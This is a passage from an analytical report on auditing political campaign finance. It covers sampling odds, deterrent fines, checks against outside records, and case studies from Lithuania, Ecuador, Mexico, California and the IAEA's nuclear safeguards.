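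The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every false entry, but a forged invoice may look real. If one in five false entries gets past, the chance that 60 checks catch at least one drops from 95% to about 91%. A bigger problem is that the formula ignores the size of entries. A fraudster may need only one false entry, and a random sample of 60 from a list of 1,000 has a 6% chance of including it. Auditors can deal with this by testing every large entry and sampling only the small ones.

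The same arithmetic applies to choosing which returns to audit. The regulator with 1,000 returns drew ten audits at random from the 800 it had not flagged. If its warning signs were useless and 20% of those returns were false too, the ten audits would have an 89% chance of finding at least one false return. If only 2.5% were false, as the regulator expected, the chance would be about 22%. One false return among the ten is therefore a reason to re-examine the warning signs, and two or three would be good grounds for replacing them.

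### How large a fine has to be

The chance of an audit also determines how large a fine must be to deter someone who weighs the risks. Let *G* be the gain from a false report and *F* the fine. The chance of getting caught, *q*, is the share of reports the regulator audits multiplied by the chance that an audit detects the falsehood. If the regulator audits 5% of reports and an audit detects a falsehood 95% of the time, *q* = 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475.

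A filer who escapes keeps the gain. One who is caught gives it back and also pays the fine. On average, then, a false report is worth (1 − *q*)*G* − *qF*. For cheating not to pay, this must be below zero, which means:

*F* > *G* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

With *q* at 0.0475, the fine must be about 20 times the gain, on top of the cheat losing the gain itself. It would have to be about 21 times the gain if the regulator let the cheat keep it.

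| Share of reports audited | Fine needed if audits detect 95% of falsehoods | Fine needed if audits detect 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 104 times the gain | 199 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 39 times |
| 10% | 9.5 times | 19 times |
| 25% | 3.2 times | 7 times |
| 50% | 1.1 times | 3 times |

If Holt's hidden billboards were worth their €4,500 price to her, a regulator that audited 5% of returns would need a fine of about €90,000 to deter her, more than four times what she could legally spend on the whole campaign. A court might well refuse to uphold that fine, since European guidance calls for penalties that are proportionate as well as dissuasive. Raising the chance of detection is usually more realistic than raising the fine.

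The law on US lobbying reports allows a civil penalty of up to $200,000 for each violation. If GAO's sample were the only way to catch a missing contribution, and every omission it found drew the full penalty, then with 160 audits for 35,735 reports the expected penalty for an omission would be only about $900. A rival or a journalist could also find the omission, which raises that figure, but the authorities seldom seek the penalty, which lowers it.

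The formula leaves out the chance that the authority acts on what its auditors find. If it penalises only half the cheats it catches, *q* halves and the fine must roughly double. If it penalises none, as when US campaign finance enforcement halted after the Federal Election Commission lost its quorum in 2025, no fine set in law is large enough to deter cheating.

People don't quite calculate as the formula assumes. Many would report honestly without any threat, and a politician may fear a scandal more than a fine. Filers also don't know the true odds of an audit. Brazilian mayors could not predict how many lotteries the government would hold, and Avis and colleagues think the mayors judged the risk partly from their own and their neighbours' audits. The formula is most useful as a warning about systems that combine rare audits with small fines, because such systems must rely almost entirely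 on honesty and fear of embarrassment.

### What sampling the entries cannot find

All these calculations assume that the false item is on the list. An audit that only samples entries cannot detect an omission such as Holt's billboards, so no fine would be large enough.

Four of the faulty reports in GAO's sample listed no contributions, so GAO caught them only because it started from the Federal Election Commission's records rather than from the reports. Electronic validation also misses what a report leaves out. After Latvia's 2018 parliamentary election, KNAB concluded that parties had failed to disclose a total of €79,183, according to LSM's *Anti-graft office finds eight parties didn't report all campaign expenses*. Checking only the fields the parties had filled in would not have found that money.

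Choosing which reports to audit raises the same problem, because a lottery among the reports received can't select a lobbyist who never registered or a campaign group that never filed. GAO's mandate does not require it to look for unregistered lobbyists, so its 7% figure covers only lobbyists who chose to report.

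## Testing entries against outside records and searching for omissions

### Bank statements and invoices

An auditor usually checks the campaign's bank statement before any other outside record. A donation without its own deposit needs explaining. If a campaign reports fifty donations of €100 but the bank shows one deposit of €5,000, one person may have supplied all the money and used other people's names. The explanation may also be innocent, because online donation platforms often pay out in bulk. In that case the auditor needs the platform's own list of payers.

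IFES recommends using bank statements to confirm that the campaign has paid the expenses it declares. An invoice with no matching payment is either an unpaid bill, which belongs among the debts, or a bill that someone else paid, which is a donation. The auditor should also check the statements line by line for deposits and payments that the return leaves out, though this search for omissions covers only one account.

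A payment shows that money moved but not what it bought, so the auditor also needs the invoice. IFES suggests checking the quantities, prices, supplier's details and sales tax. An invoice for "campaign services, €12,000" has no quantity or unit price to test, so the auditor should ask the supplier for an itemised version.

Even a detailed invoice may be false. *Ghosting the Tax Authority*, by Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, studies "ghost firms" in Ecuador, which issue fake receipts so that their clients can claim false tax deductions. The fake transactions were widespread and clustered at round numbers, at the end of the fiscal year and just below thresholds in the financial system. A campaign might buy such a receipt to inflate a claim for public reimbursement, or to explain cash it had spent on buying votes. An auditor could reasonably look for the same patterns in a campaign's invoices.

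The company register lists when a supplier was founded and who owns it, but companies write their own entries, and the five sham companies at Companies House had filed accounts too. Tax records are often better evidence. If a printer reported no sales in the month when it supposedly printed 40,000 leaflets, the auditor has a good reason to visit the printer.

### Donors

The auditor needs to know whether each donor may legally give and whether the money was really theirs. The auditor can mostly establish legal eligibility from registers. IFES suggests checking individuals against the civil service registry and corporate donors against the company register. It also recommends adding up each donor's gifts to the same recipient before comparing the total with the limit, since a donor can split a large gift into small ones.

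Regulators find it harder to tell whose money a donor gave. A €10,000 donation from someone who declared an income of €12,000 is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the money came from someone else, because the donor may have had savings or sold a car. IFES recommends the same check against tax records for lenders and self-funded candidates. A large loan from someone who could not afford it may be a disguised donation that the lender will later write off. Asking for donors' professions helps much less, since anyone can claim to be a businessperson.

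Auditors can also write to donors directly. Asking "Did you give Dana Holt €500?" encourages the donor to say yes, and can only confirm a donation the auditor already knows about. Asking "What did you give to any candidate this year, and from which account?" makes the donor supply the figure, and may reveal a gift missing from the return. Neither question will help much if the donor has agreed to lend their name to someone else's gift and lie about it.

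### Lithuania's linked databases

Lithuania does much of this checking before the campaign spends the money. Article 110 of its *Electoral Code* lists who may donate, and companies are not on the list. Citizens may give in any election. Permanent residents from other EU countries may give in European, municipal and mayoral elections, and other permanent residents only in municipal and mayoral ones.

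Two caps also apply. During a campaign, a donor may give each party or candidate no more than ten times average monthly earnings. A person's donations and party membership fees over a calendar year may not exceed 10% of the annual income they have declared for tax. For donations made before 1 May, the limit is based on income from the year before last, presumably because many people have not yet filed a newer declaration.

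A party treasurer could hardly apply the 10% cap alone, because it depends on the donor's income and on gifts to other parties. Lithuania therefore requires its Central Electoral Commission, in cooperation with the tax inspectorate, to let treasurers check donations in the commission's information system. Suppose a donor declared an income of €20,000, which makes her cap €2,000. She has paid a €100 membership fee and given €1,500 to one party, and now offers €600 to another. The second party's treasurer can find out that the new gift would take her €200 over the cap.

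According to Jouan-Stonestreet, the system links the commission's data in real time with data from the tax inspectorate, the Ministry of Justice and the state registries of residents and legal entities. Lithuania's anti-corruption agency has its own database, updated nightly, which combines donation data with tax records and other registers. IFES reports that the independent auditors who inspect each campaign can also see whether a donor was allowed to give. In some countries, the law bars auditors from accessing such registers.

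Lithuania gives treasurers a good reason to check donors in the system. If the data available at the time of the check showed that a donation was within the donor's income cap, the campaign may keep it even if it later turns out to be too large. Otherwise, the treasurer must return an impermissible donation within 15 working days, or pay it to the state within 20 if the donor is unknown. Lithuania also requires the tax inspectorate to verify that donors had enough income and to report any violations to the commission.

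These checks are good at showing whether a donor may give but poor at showing where the money came from. A businessman who wants to give €20,000 secretly could hand €2,000 to each of ten employees who earn €20,000 a year, and all ten would pass. The income cap still helps because it forces him to find ten people, any of whom might talk. An investigator with access to tax records could also notice that ten colleagues all gave the maximum in the same week. The cap has no effect on cash that never enters the system.

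### Discounts and other favours

When a supplier gives a campaign a secret discount, the return is wrong even though the invoice and the bank statement agree. Doublet reports that GRECO's evaluators heard of broadcasters in what is now North Macedonia giving parties discounts of up to 97%. At that rate, a party would pay €300 for advertising worth €10,000. The invoice and the bank statement would both show €300, so an auditor comparing them would not detect the €9,700 gift.

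To find a donation hidden in discounted advertising, an auditor has to know what the advertising was worth. Romanian law, when Doublet reviewed it in 2011, treated discounts above 20% as donations, a rule that can only be applied if the normal price is known. Lithuania's electoral commission partly solves this problem by publishing the rates that media outlets charge during a campaign. Published rates can mislead, though, because big customers seldom pay them. A fairer comparison is the price the same broadcaster charged another customer, ideally a rival party, in the same week.

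Donated labour is even harder to price. Doublet mentions companies in Slovenia employing people who then went to work for a party, and IFES warns of gifts in kind disguised as volunteering. There may be no invoice for such help, but if a construction company paid a supposed volunteer's salary while she worked full-time for the campaign, payroll tax records may show those payments.

### Where misreporting concentrates

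*Unwilling or unable to cheat* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) measured how much difference an outside record makes, using an experiment with a representative sample of more than 40,000 income tax filers in Denmark. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

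Employers and other third parties report some income, such as wages, to the Danish tax authority, but the authority relies on taxpayers to report other income, such as much of what the self-employed earn. The audits found that people evaded almost no tax on income that third parties reported, but a substantial share of the tax due on income that only they reported. The 2010 working-paper version put the evasion rates at 0.3% and 37%. Because third parties reported about 95% of all income, overall evasion was modest.

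Those figures alone do not prove that outside reports make people declare their income honestly, since wage earners and the self-employed may differ in other ways. The letters and earlier audits are better evidence. They raised self-reported income but had no effect on income that third parties had already reported, presumably because there was little left to correct. *No Taxation without Information* (2013) reports a similar result from two randomised experiments among more than 400,000 firms in Chile, where announcing extra monitoring had less effect on transactions that already left a paper trail.

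Campaign returns contain the same mixture, with donations by bank transfer resembling wages and the value of a borrowed office resembling a self-employed plumber's cash income. If the Danish pattern carries over, auditors should spend most of their time on gifts in kind, discounts and cash, even when bank donations make up most of the money. The comparison is imperfect because Danish employers benefit from reporting wages, which they deduct from their profits. A cloud provider billing for computing power has similar reasons to keep good records, but a supporter who lends a campaign an office may want the figure to be as low as the candidate does.

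### Corrected revenue and new costs in Ecuador

In Ecuador, outside records changed what firms reported but hardly changed the tax they paid. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) examines the tax authority's first large-scale use of such records. Firms that want to deduct their purchases must list each supplier and the amount they bought. The authority added up these lists to estimate each supplier's sales, and supplemented the estimate with customs, credit card and bank data. The result was usually a minimum, because not every customer files a list.

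Among about 88,500 incorporated firms, 24% of returns declared less revenue than these outside records showed. In 2011 and 2012 the authority sent almost 8,000 notices asking selected firms to amend returns they had filed. Since the year's business was over, a firm could change only what it reported. Only 10–20% of the notified firms filed an amended return. This was partly because some notices never reached the right person, but mainly because the authority had little power to punish firms that ignored it.

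In its letters about returns filed in 2008, the authority told firms only that it had found a discrepancy. In those about returns filed in 2009 and 2010, it also gave its figure for the firm's revenue. Firms that knew the figure raised their declared revenue by 93 cents for every dollar of discrepancy, and 36% of those that amended matched the figure exactly. Firms that did not know it added only 36 cents per dollar, and apparently continued to misreport after receiving the letter.

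Firms also raised their declared costs, by 96 cents for each dollar of added revenue. A specimen letter shows how little was left to tax. It compares declared revenue of $190,500 with the authority's figure of $255,300, a gap of $64,800. Applying the average responses to this gap gives:

- Added revenue: 0.93 × $64,800 = $60,264.
- Added costs: 0.96 × $60,264 = $57,853.
- Added profit: $60,264 − $57,853 = $2,411.

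Ecuadorian firms had to give 15% of profit to their employees and pay 25% tax on the rest, so the correction would yield about $510 in tax. If the whole gap had been untaxed profit, the tax would have been $13,770.

Some of the new costs may have been real. Carrillo and colleagues argue that a firm has a reason to hide both sales and expenses, because it then looks like a small business with an ordinary profit margin, and tax staff chose whom to audit partly by that margin. Once the authority exposed the sales, a firm could report genuine expenses that it had hidden. But honest bookkeeping errors are unlikely to explain the overall pattern. More than half of the notices concerned gaps above $50,000, and 28% of the firms had first declared no revenue. Firms most often put the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which is hard to verify.

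Checking one line can therefore move the error to a line that nobody is checking. Dana Holt could do the same. Suppose the regulator confronts her with the billboards and the true value of the office, which bring her spending to €21,950. She corrects both entries, but in the same amended return she reduces hall hire from €2,700 to €700, saying that the other €2,000 paid for ordinary party meetings. Her spending is now €19,950, just under the €20,000 limit. An auditor who checked only the two corrections would be satisfied with them.

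The remedy is to compare the amended return with the original and test every entry that has changed, starting with those the regulator did not ask about. It also helps to question the filer before telling her the figure from the outside record. If the auditor asks Holt for a full list of outdoor advertising and then compares it with the billboard company's order book, the comparison tests her honesty as well as the entry. The Ecuadorian results suggest that such an open question will bring in less money, so the auditor should reveal the figure afterwards if her list is incomplete.

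### Building an estimate without the return

A search for omissions is often easiest to start in online advertising archives, such as Meta's Ad Library, which shows who paid for each political advertisement and a range for the amount spent. Holt declared €3,900 of online advertising. If an archive showed twelve advertisements at €400 to €499 each, the total would be between €4,800 and €5,988, at least €900 more than she declared. The auditor should search for Holt's name as well as her account, because somebody else may have paid. These archives cover less in the EU since Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising there in October 2025.

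Regulators need field monitors to check spending on outdoor advertising and rallies. IFES advises regulators to decide in advance whether these monitors should estimate costs, interview campaign staff or demand documents. It also notes that if regulators publish monitors' reports, some monitors may tone down what they saw to avoid criticism.

How monitors choose which events to attend matters as much as how carefully they count. A monitor who picks rallies from the party's own schedule can discover that a rally was larger than the party reported, but not that the party held another one it didn't list. The regulator needs patrols, local newspapers or social media posts to find unlisted rallies. If monitors find 40 events without using the party's schedule, and only 30 of them appear in the return, the party has probably also left out a large share of the events the monitors didn't find.

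Complaints reveal items that monitors missed. Lithuania accepts them through an online "advertising trap" portal, and Albania's electoral commission also takes them online. Rivals complain for their own advantage, and IFES warns that just opening an investigation can generate a headline, but a photograph of an unreported billboard is good evidence whoever took it. The United States requires complainants to swear to their claims under penalty of perjury, which discourages fabricated complaints but probably also some true reports from frightened employees. Complaints are much less useful for estimating a campaign's total spending, because they cluster where the contest is fiercest.

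### Field monitoring in Mexico

Mexico's National Electoral Institute (INE) tests entries against outside records and searches for omissions on a large scale. It audits parties' and candidates' reports of income and spending, and its staff patrol streets, photograph publicity, record web pages and visit campaign events. INE's *Dictamen consolidado que presenta la Comisión de Fiscalización al Consejo General* (2024) presents its findings on the 2024 federal campaigns.

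INE began monitoring before the official campaign started. In 2023 the main parties held contests to choose "coordinators", who were in effect their future presidential candidates. Under guidelines cited by INE (2023), staff were to look for events and publicity in this early period, whatever name the organisers gave them. According to IECM, Mexico City's electoral institute, the contest rules provided for monitoring of events, tours and the distribution of publicity, and capped spending at about 34.4 million pesos per contestant. Mexico's electoral tribunal later upheld a fine of 472,121 pesos on an opposition coalition that had not documented its social media advertising or filed its report on time. A regulator that waited for the legal start of the campaign would have missed this spending, as happens in the countries where early spending goes unreported.

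Figures for one set of pre-campaigns, the contests for party nominations, appear in a press digest from Mexico's lower house of parliament. The digest, by Cámara de Diputados (2024), lists this fieldwork:

| Kind of evidence | Number |
|---|---|
| Street monitoring exercises | 464 |
| Visits to public events and campaign offices | 230 |
| Records from printed media | 221 |
| Records from web pages | 1,475 |

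INE penalised unreported spending more often than any other conduct in these pre-campaigns. Its audit was clearly substantive, judged by whether an authority ever finds missing items. The pre-campaigns also reported spending 64.4 million pesos but receiving only 59.4 million. Unpaid bills or income that somebody forgot to report could explain the difference.

After the 2024 campaigns, INE's council debated fines of more than 1,420 million pesos across all the parties, according to the news site Vocero. The alleged offences included unreported rallies, late reports and prohibited contributions. INE had also found billboards and painted walls that no party would admit to. These show a weakness of fieldwork, because a photograph proves that somebody paid for a billboard, but the regulator still has to establish who paid and whether the candidate agreed to it. Like the Companies House totals,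 the fines partly reflect how much effort the authority puts into checking, and they also depend on how INE sets the fine for each offence.

Event counts are rougher evidence. In the presidential pre-campaign of 2023–24, according to Palco Quintanarroense (2024), Xóchitl Gálvez reported 324 events and spending of 62.7 million pesos, while Claudia Sheinbaum reported 546 events and 39.0 million. That is about 194,000 pesos per event for Gálvez and 71,000 for Sheinbaum. The difference does not show that Sheinbaum hid spending, because a meeting in a village hall costs far less than a stadium rally and the totals include advertising unrelated to events. The event counts also came from the parties' own reports. The ratio is a reason to look at a few of the cheaper events, but only a count made on the spot could show whether their reported costs were plausible.

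### The cost of a rally

Suppose a monitor attends an evening rally in a Mexican town. She photographs the stage, estimates the number of chairs by counting one block and multiplying by the number of blocks, and records the number plates of the buses parked nearby. An auditor then prices each item from suppliers' quotations and compares the result with the party's return.

| Item | Monitor's count | Price each (pesos) | Estimate (pesos) | In the return (pesos) |
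|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage and sound | 1 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Chairs | 3,000 | 12 | 36,000 | 24,000 |
| Buses | 40 | 6,000 | 240,000 | 60,000 |
| T-shirts | 1,500 | 70 | 105,000 | 0 |
| Band | 1 | 45,000 | 45,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **486,000** | **144,000** |

The gap is 342,000 pesos, but the auditor should not yet call it hidden spending. The party says it entered the T-shirts under general campaign materials, and the auditor finds them there at the right price, which removes 105,000 pesos. Five of the buses were ordinary coaches on a scheduled route, which removes another 30,000. The party also says the band played for free. Under a rule that counts gifts in kind as spending, the party still had to report the band at its market value, so the 45,000 pesos stay in the gap.

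The remaining 207,000 pesos consists of 12,000 for chairs, 45,000 for the band and 150,000 for 25 buses. The total depends mostly on the buses. If each bus cost 4,500 pesos instead of 6,000, the total would fall to 169,500, and any error in the monitor's count of buses would change it further. The number plates are the most useful thing in her notebook, because the auditor can ask the bus companies who hired each vehicle. If a company had invoiced a friendly trade union, the auditor would have proof instead of an estimate.

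INE's audit regulations require it to value unreported spending at the highest price in its table of comparable purchases. This makes concealment more expensive than honest reporting and spares INE an argument over each price. But INE's totals for unreported spending will therefore tend to overstate what the parties spent.

### What nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors discovered in 1991 how little a correct set of books can prove. Countries that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons must declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors measure the material, examine the accounts and use seals and cameras to detect any removal. Their basic calculation resembles the balance in a campaign return:

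Material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

A large remainder suggests that material has gone missing or that someone has measured badly. But if a country never enters a stock of uranium in its books, the stock affects none of the four terms, and the books can still balance. Holt's accounts balanced for the same reason, even though they left out the billboards.

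Before 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) mainly verified declared material at declared sites. The agency could ask for a special inspection elsewhere, but it did not use that power to look for secret facilities. Iraq passed its routine inspections throughout the 1980s. After the Gulf War, inspectors with far wider powers under a UN Security Council resolution uncovered a large undeclared programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place in buildings not on the inspectors' list at Tuwaitha, a research centre they had visited regularly.

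The IAEA soon showed that tests of declared material could also point to omissions. In 1992 it analysed samples from North Korea and concluded that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. In 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of two further sites that the evidence had led it to suspect, but North Korea refused.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must report more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and take environmental samples, in which tiny particles may reveal undeclared work. They also compare the declarations with satellite images, trade data and other outside information. Countries are free not to sign, and even with these powers inspectors cannot prove that nothing is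 hidden.

The IAEA's annual conclusions reflect this difference. For a country without the protocol, it normally concludes only that the declared nuclear material remained in peaceful use. It extends the conclusion to all nuclear material only where the protocol is in force and a wider evaluation has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. An election authority that has traced every entry in a return, but has not searched for missing ones, could likewise limit its verdict to the declared money.

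## The staff, money, time and legal powers a substantive audit needs

A regulator may know how to look for missing money and still not do it. California's Political Reform Act, which voters approved in 1974, requires the state to audit a random quarter of lobbying firms and a quarter of the organisations that employ lobbyists every other year. Robert Stern, who helped draft the Act, said in testimony published by CalMatters that the drafters wanted auditors to examine supporting records in the field, so that statements were not only "reviewed on their face". According to Bloomberg Government's *California Skirts Mandated Checks on Lobbyists Spending Millions* (2026), the law called for more than 1,200 of these audits from 2019 to 2025, but the state's tax agency, the Franchise Tax Board, completed five.

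A substantive audit needs staff with the right skills, money to pay them, enough time to reach a verdict while it still matters, and the legal power to demand documents from the filer and others. A regulator that lacks any of these tends to do only the cheaper formal check.

### People with the right skills

GRECO's evaluators thought that the oversight bodies in 13 of the 39 countries they had examined by November 2011 had too few staff. Doublet gives numbers for eight of them:

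| Country | Staff overseeing political money |
|---|---|
| Spain | 18 |
| Turkey | 6 auditors and 3 administrators |
| Germany | 8 |
| Poland | 8 |
| Bosnia and Herzegovina | 7, for 100 parties |
| Portugal | 3 executives and 2 assistants |
| Serbia | 4 |
| Estonia | 2 |

These figures are old, and several of the countries have since reorganised their oversight. Doublet says Armenia's check was only formal because of a shortage of staff and money.

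Regulators need auditors with the right skills as well as enough of them. Poland hired private accountancy firms to audit its political parties, but they lacked the skills to investigate suspicious donations and spending. San Francisco, which audits every local candidate who takes public money, recruited three auditors from "big four" accounting firms in the winter of 2024–25. They had experience of checking the records of multi-million-dollar organisations against regulations, but the San Francisco Ethics Commission (2025) acknowledged that they were new to campaign finance. Accountants like these already know how to trace payments, but they may need time to learn campaign finance rules, such as that free use of an office counts as a donation.

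Auditing a small campaign can take as much skill as auditing a large one. The California Franchise Tax Board's *Political Reform Audit Resources*, a draft budget request for 2024–25, assigns cases with up to about 100 transactions to junior auditors and those with 1,000 or more to specialists, but says local candidates' cases often turn out harder than they looked, because inexperienced filers make more mistakes and auditors spend extra time explaining the rules to them.

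### How many hours each party gets

Bosnia and Herzegovina is the one country in the table for which Doublet also gives the number of parties, so it is possible to estimate how much attention each party could have received. If each of the seven employees worked 1,600 hours a year:

- Total time: 7 × 1,600 = 11,200 hours.
- Time per party: 11,200 ÷ 100 = 112 hours.

That is almost three working weeks if the staff did nothing else. If they spent a third of their time on training, correspondence and penalties, 75 hours would remain.

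Few regulators publish how long an audit takes. The Washington Public Disclosure Commission, which oversees campaign money in Washington State, estimated that ten audits of limited scope would take 100 to 200 hours in total. For other audits, dividing the staff's time by the number of audits gives a rough figure:

| Audit | Hours each | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| Limited audit, Washington State | 10–20 | The commission's estimate |
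| Political audits, California | About 104 | 26 posts and 400 audits a year, as planned |
| Publicly financed candidates, San Francisco | About 200 | 3 auditors, 14 months, 27 audits |
| Municipalities, Brazil | 400–1,200 | 10–15 auditors for one or two 40-hour weeks |

The figures for California and San Francisco are probably too high, because California's 26 posts include supervisors and computer staff, and San Francisco had a vacancy for part of the period. The San Francisco Ethics Commission's *Presentation on Completion of 2024 Public Financing Audits* (2026) dates the last of the 27 audits to March 2026. The time varies a lot even within one agency. The California Franchise Tax Board's *Political reform audit* says the examination of a filer's records can take from a few hours to several days.

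On these figures, Bosnia's staff had time to go beyond a formal check and give every party a limited audit. They probably couldn't have done the kind of audit San Francisco gives a candidate, especially since a national party with local branches usually takes more work to audit than one candidate. They could also have spent 448 hours on each of the 25 largest parties and done only a formal check on the rest. A shortage of staff is seldom the reason a regulator does no substantive audits, though it does limit how many it can do.

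### Money

The US Federal Election Commission's (FEC) staff fell from 356 in 2010 to 255, while federal campaign receipts rose from $5 billion to an estimated $24 billion in 2026, according to UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months*, which relays reporting by The Independent and The New York Times. That is about $14 million of receipts per employee in 2010 and $94 million now.

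Receipts per employee exaggerate the change in workload, partly because of inflation and partly because a $50,000 advertisement takes up one line in a report, just like a $5 donation. The number of transactions is a better guide, and it has grown even faster, from 45 million in the 2012 election cycle to 503 million in 2024, according to the FEC's *Fiscal Year 2027 Draft Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). But it also exaggerates the change in workload. The FEC attributes more than 80% of the increase between 2016 and 2020 to intermediaries that pass on other people's donations and must list every one, including some under a dollar. A computer can handle most of those lines, and few would interest an auditor.

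The FEC Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Staffing, Hiring, and Retention at the FEC* (2024) attributes half of the agency's staff decline between September 2015 and September 2022 to a budget that had not kept up with inflation. The FEC's staff shrank by 11.5% over that period, while total staff at 32 medium-sized independent federal agencies grew by 0.5%. FEC employees were less likely to leave than employees elsewhere, but the agency did not fully replace those who left. Congress has since given the FEC $80.9 million a year for three years running.

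When money is short, substantive audits suffer more than formal checks, because the formal checks are staffed first. The FEC's analysts must review nearly every report, however few analysts there are. In the 2025 financial year the agency still processed 88% of reports within 30 days, above its target of 65%. The only audits it must carry out are those of publicly funded presidential campaigns. In a notice on its audit process, the FEC explains that its Audit Division recommends audits "within the resource limitations of the Division", and it mostly chooses committees whose reports have already failed the review.

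A larger budget does not help if the regulator can't fill its posts. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2020) published a performance audit of the city's Ethics Commission, which then had 24 budgeted positions. An average of 19% of the commission's positions were vacant over four years, which contributed to slow audits and enforcement. The commission lacked the capacity to recruit, and in 2019–20 it left more than 18% of its salary budget unspent.

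### Time before the verdict stops mattering

A backlog can ruin an otherwise good audit. Spain's report on the 2005 accounts came out only in 2008, a delay Doublet links to the audit court's small team. Hungary's audit office checked the parties in parliament only once every two years.

Based on the hours above, if a proper audit took 200 hours, Bosnia's seven employees could finish 56 a year. Auditing all 100 parties would take almost two years, and by then two more sets of accounts would have arrived. If the employees also faced the two-month limit on penalties that GRECO found in Armenia and Georgia, they would finish about nine audits before the limit expired, and the other 91 parties could no longer be fined.

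San Francisco tries to prevent this by planning audits around the electoral calendar. According to *Audits Update Report* (Wilson, 2025), the city audits publicly financed candidates in the year after an election and a selection of other committees the year after that. The second group has to be small because the same staff are by then administering public funds for the next election. Wilson, the city's audit manager, wants to finish each cycle before the next begins so that unfinished audits don't pile up.

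A shortage of commissioners can also delay cases, and hiring more auditors would not fix that. According to UA.News, more than 300 cases are waiting at the FEC, which has too few commissioners to vote on them, and 95 of those cases are approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties in court.

California selected a lobbying firm for audit in 2023 but never completed the audit. Federal prosecutors later accused the lobbyist who ran it of helping to siphon money from a campaign account, and he pleaded guilty to related charges. His lawyer says the offences had nothing to do with the lobbying business, so an audit of its disclosures might well have found nothing. But the audit would have covered some of the years in question, and auditors might have asked about the payments while they were recent.

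### Power to demand documents

Without the legal power to verify a party's figures, a larger staff can only reread the same papers. French and Norwegian officials lacked this power when GRECO visited. Romania's electoral authority could question the parties but, according to Doublet, had no power to request information from organisations connected with them. A party could therefore have moved a payment to a connected foundation, whose books the authority had no right to see.

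A regulator needs the power to get information from the filer and a separate power to get it from everybody else. The filer can be made to produce documents like those on the California Franchise Tax Board's list for auditors: copies of contributors' cheques, deposit slips, bank statements, invoices and lists of advertising purchases. An auditor can use these to test most entries in a return, but would need the power to question the billboard company to find Dana Holt's billboards.

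This second power is rarer. The Finnish audit office, for example, lacks it. No national audit office in an EU country can investigate individual private contributions, according to *The audit of political party financing by supreme audit institutions*, a 2024 policy brief from SIGMA, a joint OECD and EU programme that advises governments on public administration.

Either power also needs a penalty behind it, as the ignored letters in Ecuador show.

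### When the law requires an audit of every party

SIGMA's *The audit of political party financing by supreme audit institutions* (2024) warns mainly about laws that require audits without providing the resources to do them. In parts of the Western Balkans and the EU's neighbourhood, the law requires the national audit office to audit all parties and all election campaigns. It allows no exemptions or priorities, and the office gets no extra resources. Where there are many parties and frequent elections, the office has less time for its main job of auditing government spending, and less freedom to decide what to audit.

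Supporters of these laws, including the Council of Europe, reply that a young democracy needs somebody reliable to examine party accounts, at least for a while, so that parties learn to handle public money professionally. They consider the burden on the audit office minor in comparison. SIGMA points out that the audit offices in these countries are often as new as the parties, and it also worries that the work will damage the offices' independence.

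Neither side gives figures for how many hours the work takes or how many other audits it displaces, so the size of the burden is unclear. The reply is persuasive about the need for a trusted auditor, but that need doesn't mean the auditor must examine every party, including those with almost no money. An office that has to audit 100 parties with staff for 30 will probably give all 100 a light check. SIGMA recommends letting the office choose which parties to audit through a transparent risk assessment and paying for the additional work. A supporter of trusted auditors could accept both recommendations.

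SIGMA also recommends that audit offices examine only financial statements and leave wider monitoring and investigation to others. This recommendation is more doubtful because, although it would save time, nobody will look for unreported money if no other body has the staff or powers to do so.

### Ways to make a small staff go further

Exemptions save the most work with the least loss of coverage. European guidelines cited by SIGMA suggest that states might exempt parties that receive no public money and have no significant finances. California already applies thresholds, such as $15,000 raised or spent for state legislative candidates, but only $2,000 for local candidates.

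Campaign spending can be concentrated in a few committees. In San Francisco, 318 committees reported spending $95.1 million in 2023 and 2024. The 27 that the city had to audit accounted for only 17% of this, so Wilson's team chose six more, mainly because they had spent the most. Those six accounted for 38%. The city can therefore cover about 55% of reported spending by auditing 33 committees, about a tenth of the total.

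The threshold depends on reported spending, so a committee may fall below it by hiding most of what it spends. Wilson plans to add some lower-spending committees later, chosen by risk. A few random audits below the threshold would also be useful.

**Rotation** would have let Bosnia's staff give each party a thorough audit every second year, if 200 hours were enough for one. But auditors would reach some accounts later, so rotation is unworkable where the time limit for imposing penalties is only months.

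Fees could pay for more auditors, but a flat fee would be unfair. In 2024 the Franchise Tax Board asked for about $2 million more a year, which would have nearly doubled its funding for political audits, to roughly $4 million. Divided among 400 audits, that is about $10,000 each, which is trivial for a national party but two-thirds of the budget of a candidate who spends $15,000. A small percentage deducted from public subsidies would be fairer and easier to collect. Letting the regulator keep the fines it imposes would be worse, because every accused party could say that the auditor was paid to find fault.

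Shared databases, such as Lithuania's, save staff from checking each donor by hand. They require a legal right to combine tax records with donation records. They don't reveal unreported spending, but they give the auditor more time to look for it.

Automation has helped the FEC handle more reports with fewer people, but the agency says it has begun to exhaust these savings. New software also costs money up front. The system FEC analysts use to review transactions is more than 20 years old, and a project to replace the agency's filing software needed an $8.8 million federal grant, half of which the FEC must repay. Most of this technology speeds up the formal check. It leads to deeper audits only if managers move the freed staff to substantive work, and a budget office may prefer to cut their posts.

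Sometimes the cheapest remedy for a regulator's lack of resources is to require less reporting. The FEC has recommended that Congress let intermediaries stop itemising very small donations. The recipients would still report them, and the agency would have far fewer lines to process.

### Whether more resources produce deeper audits

Transparency International's *Political finance oversight*, a review covering sub-Saharan Africa, reports a consensus that a regulator's effectiveness depends on independence, a clear mandate, adequate resources and the capacity to enforce the rules. This is plausible, but experts may agree because well-funded regulators also tend to have better laws and more willing governments.

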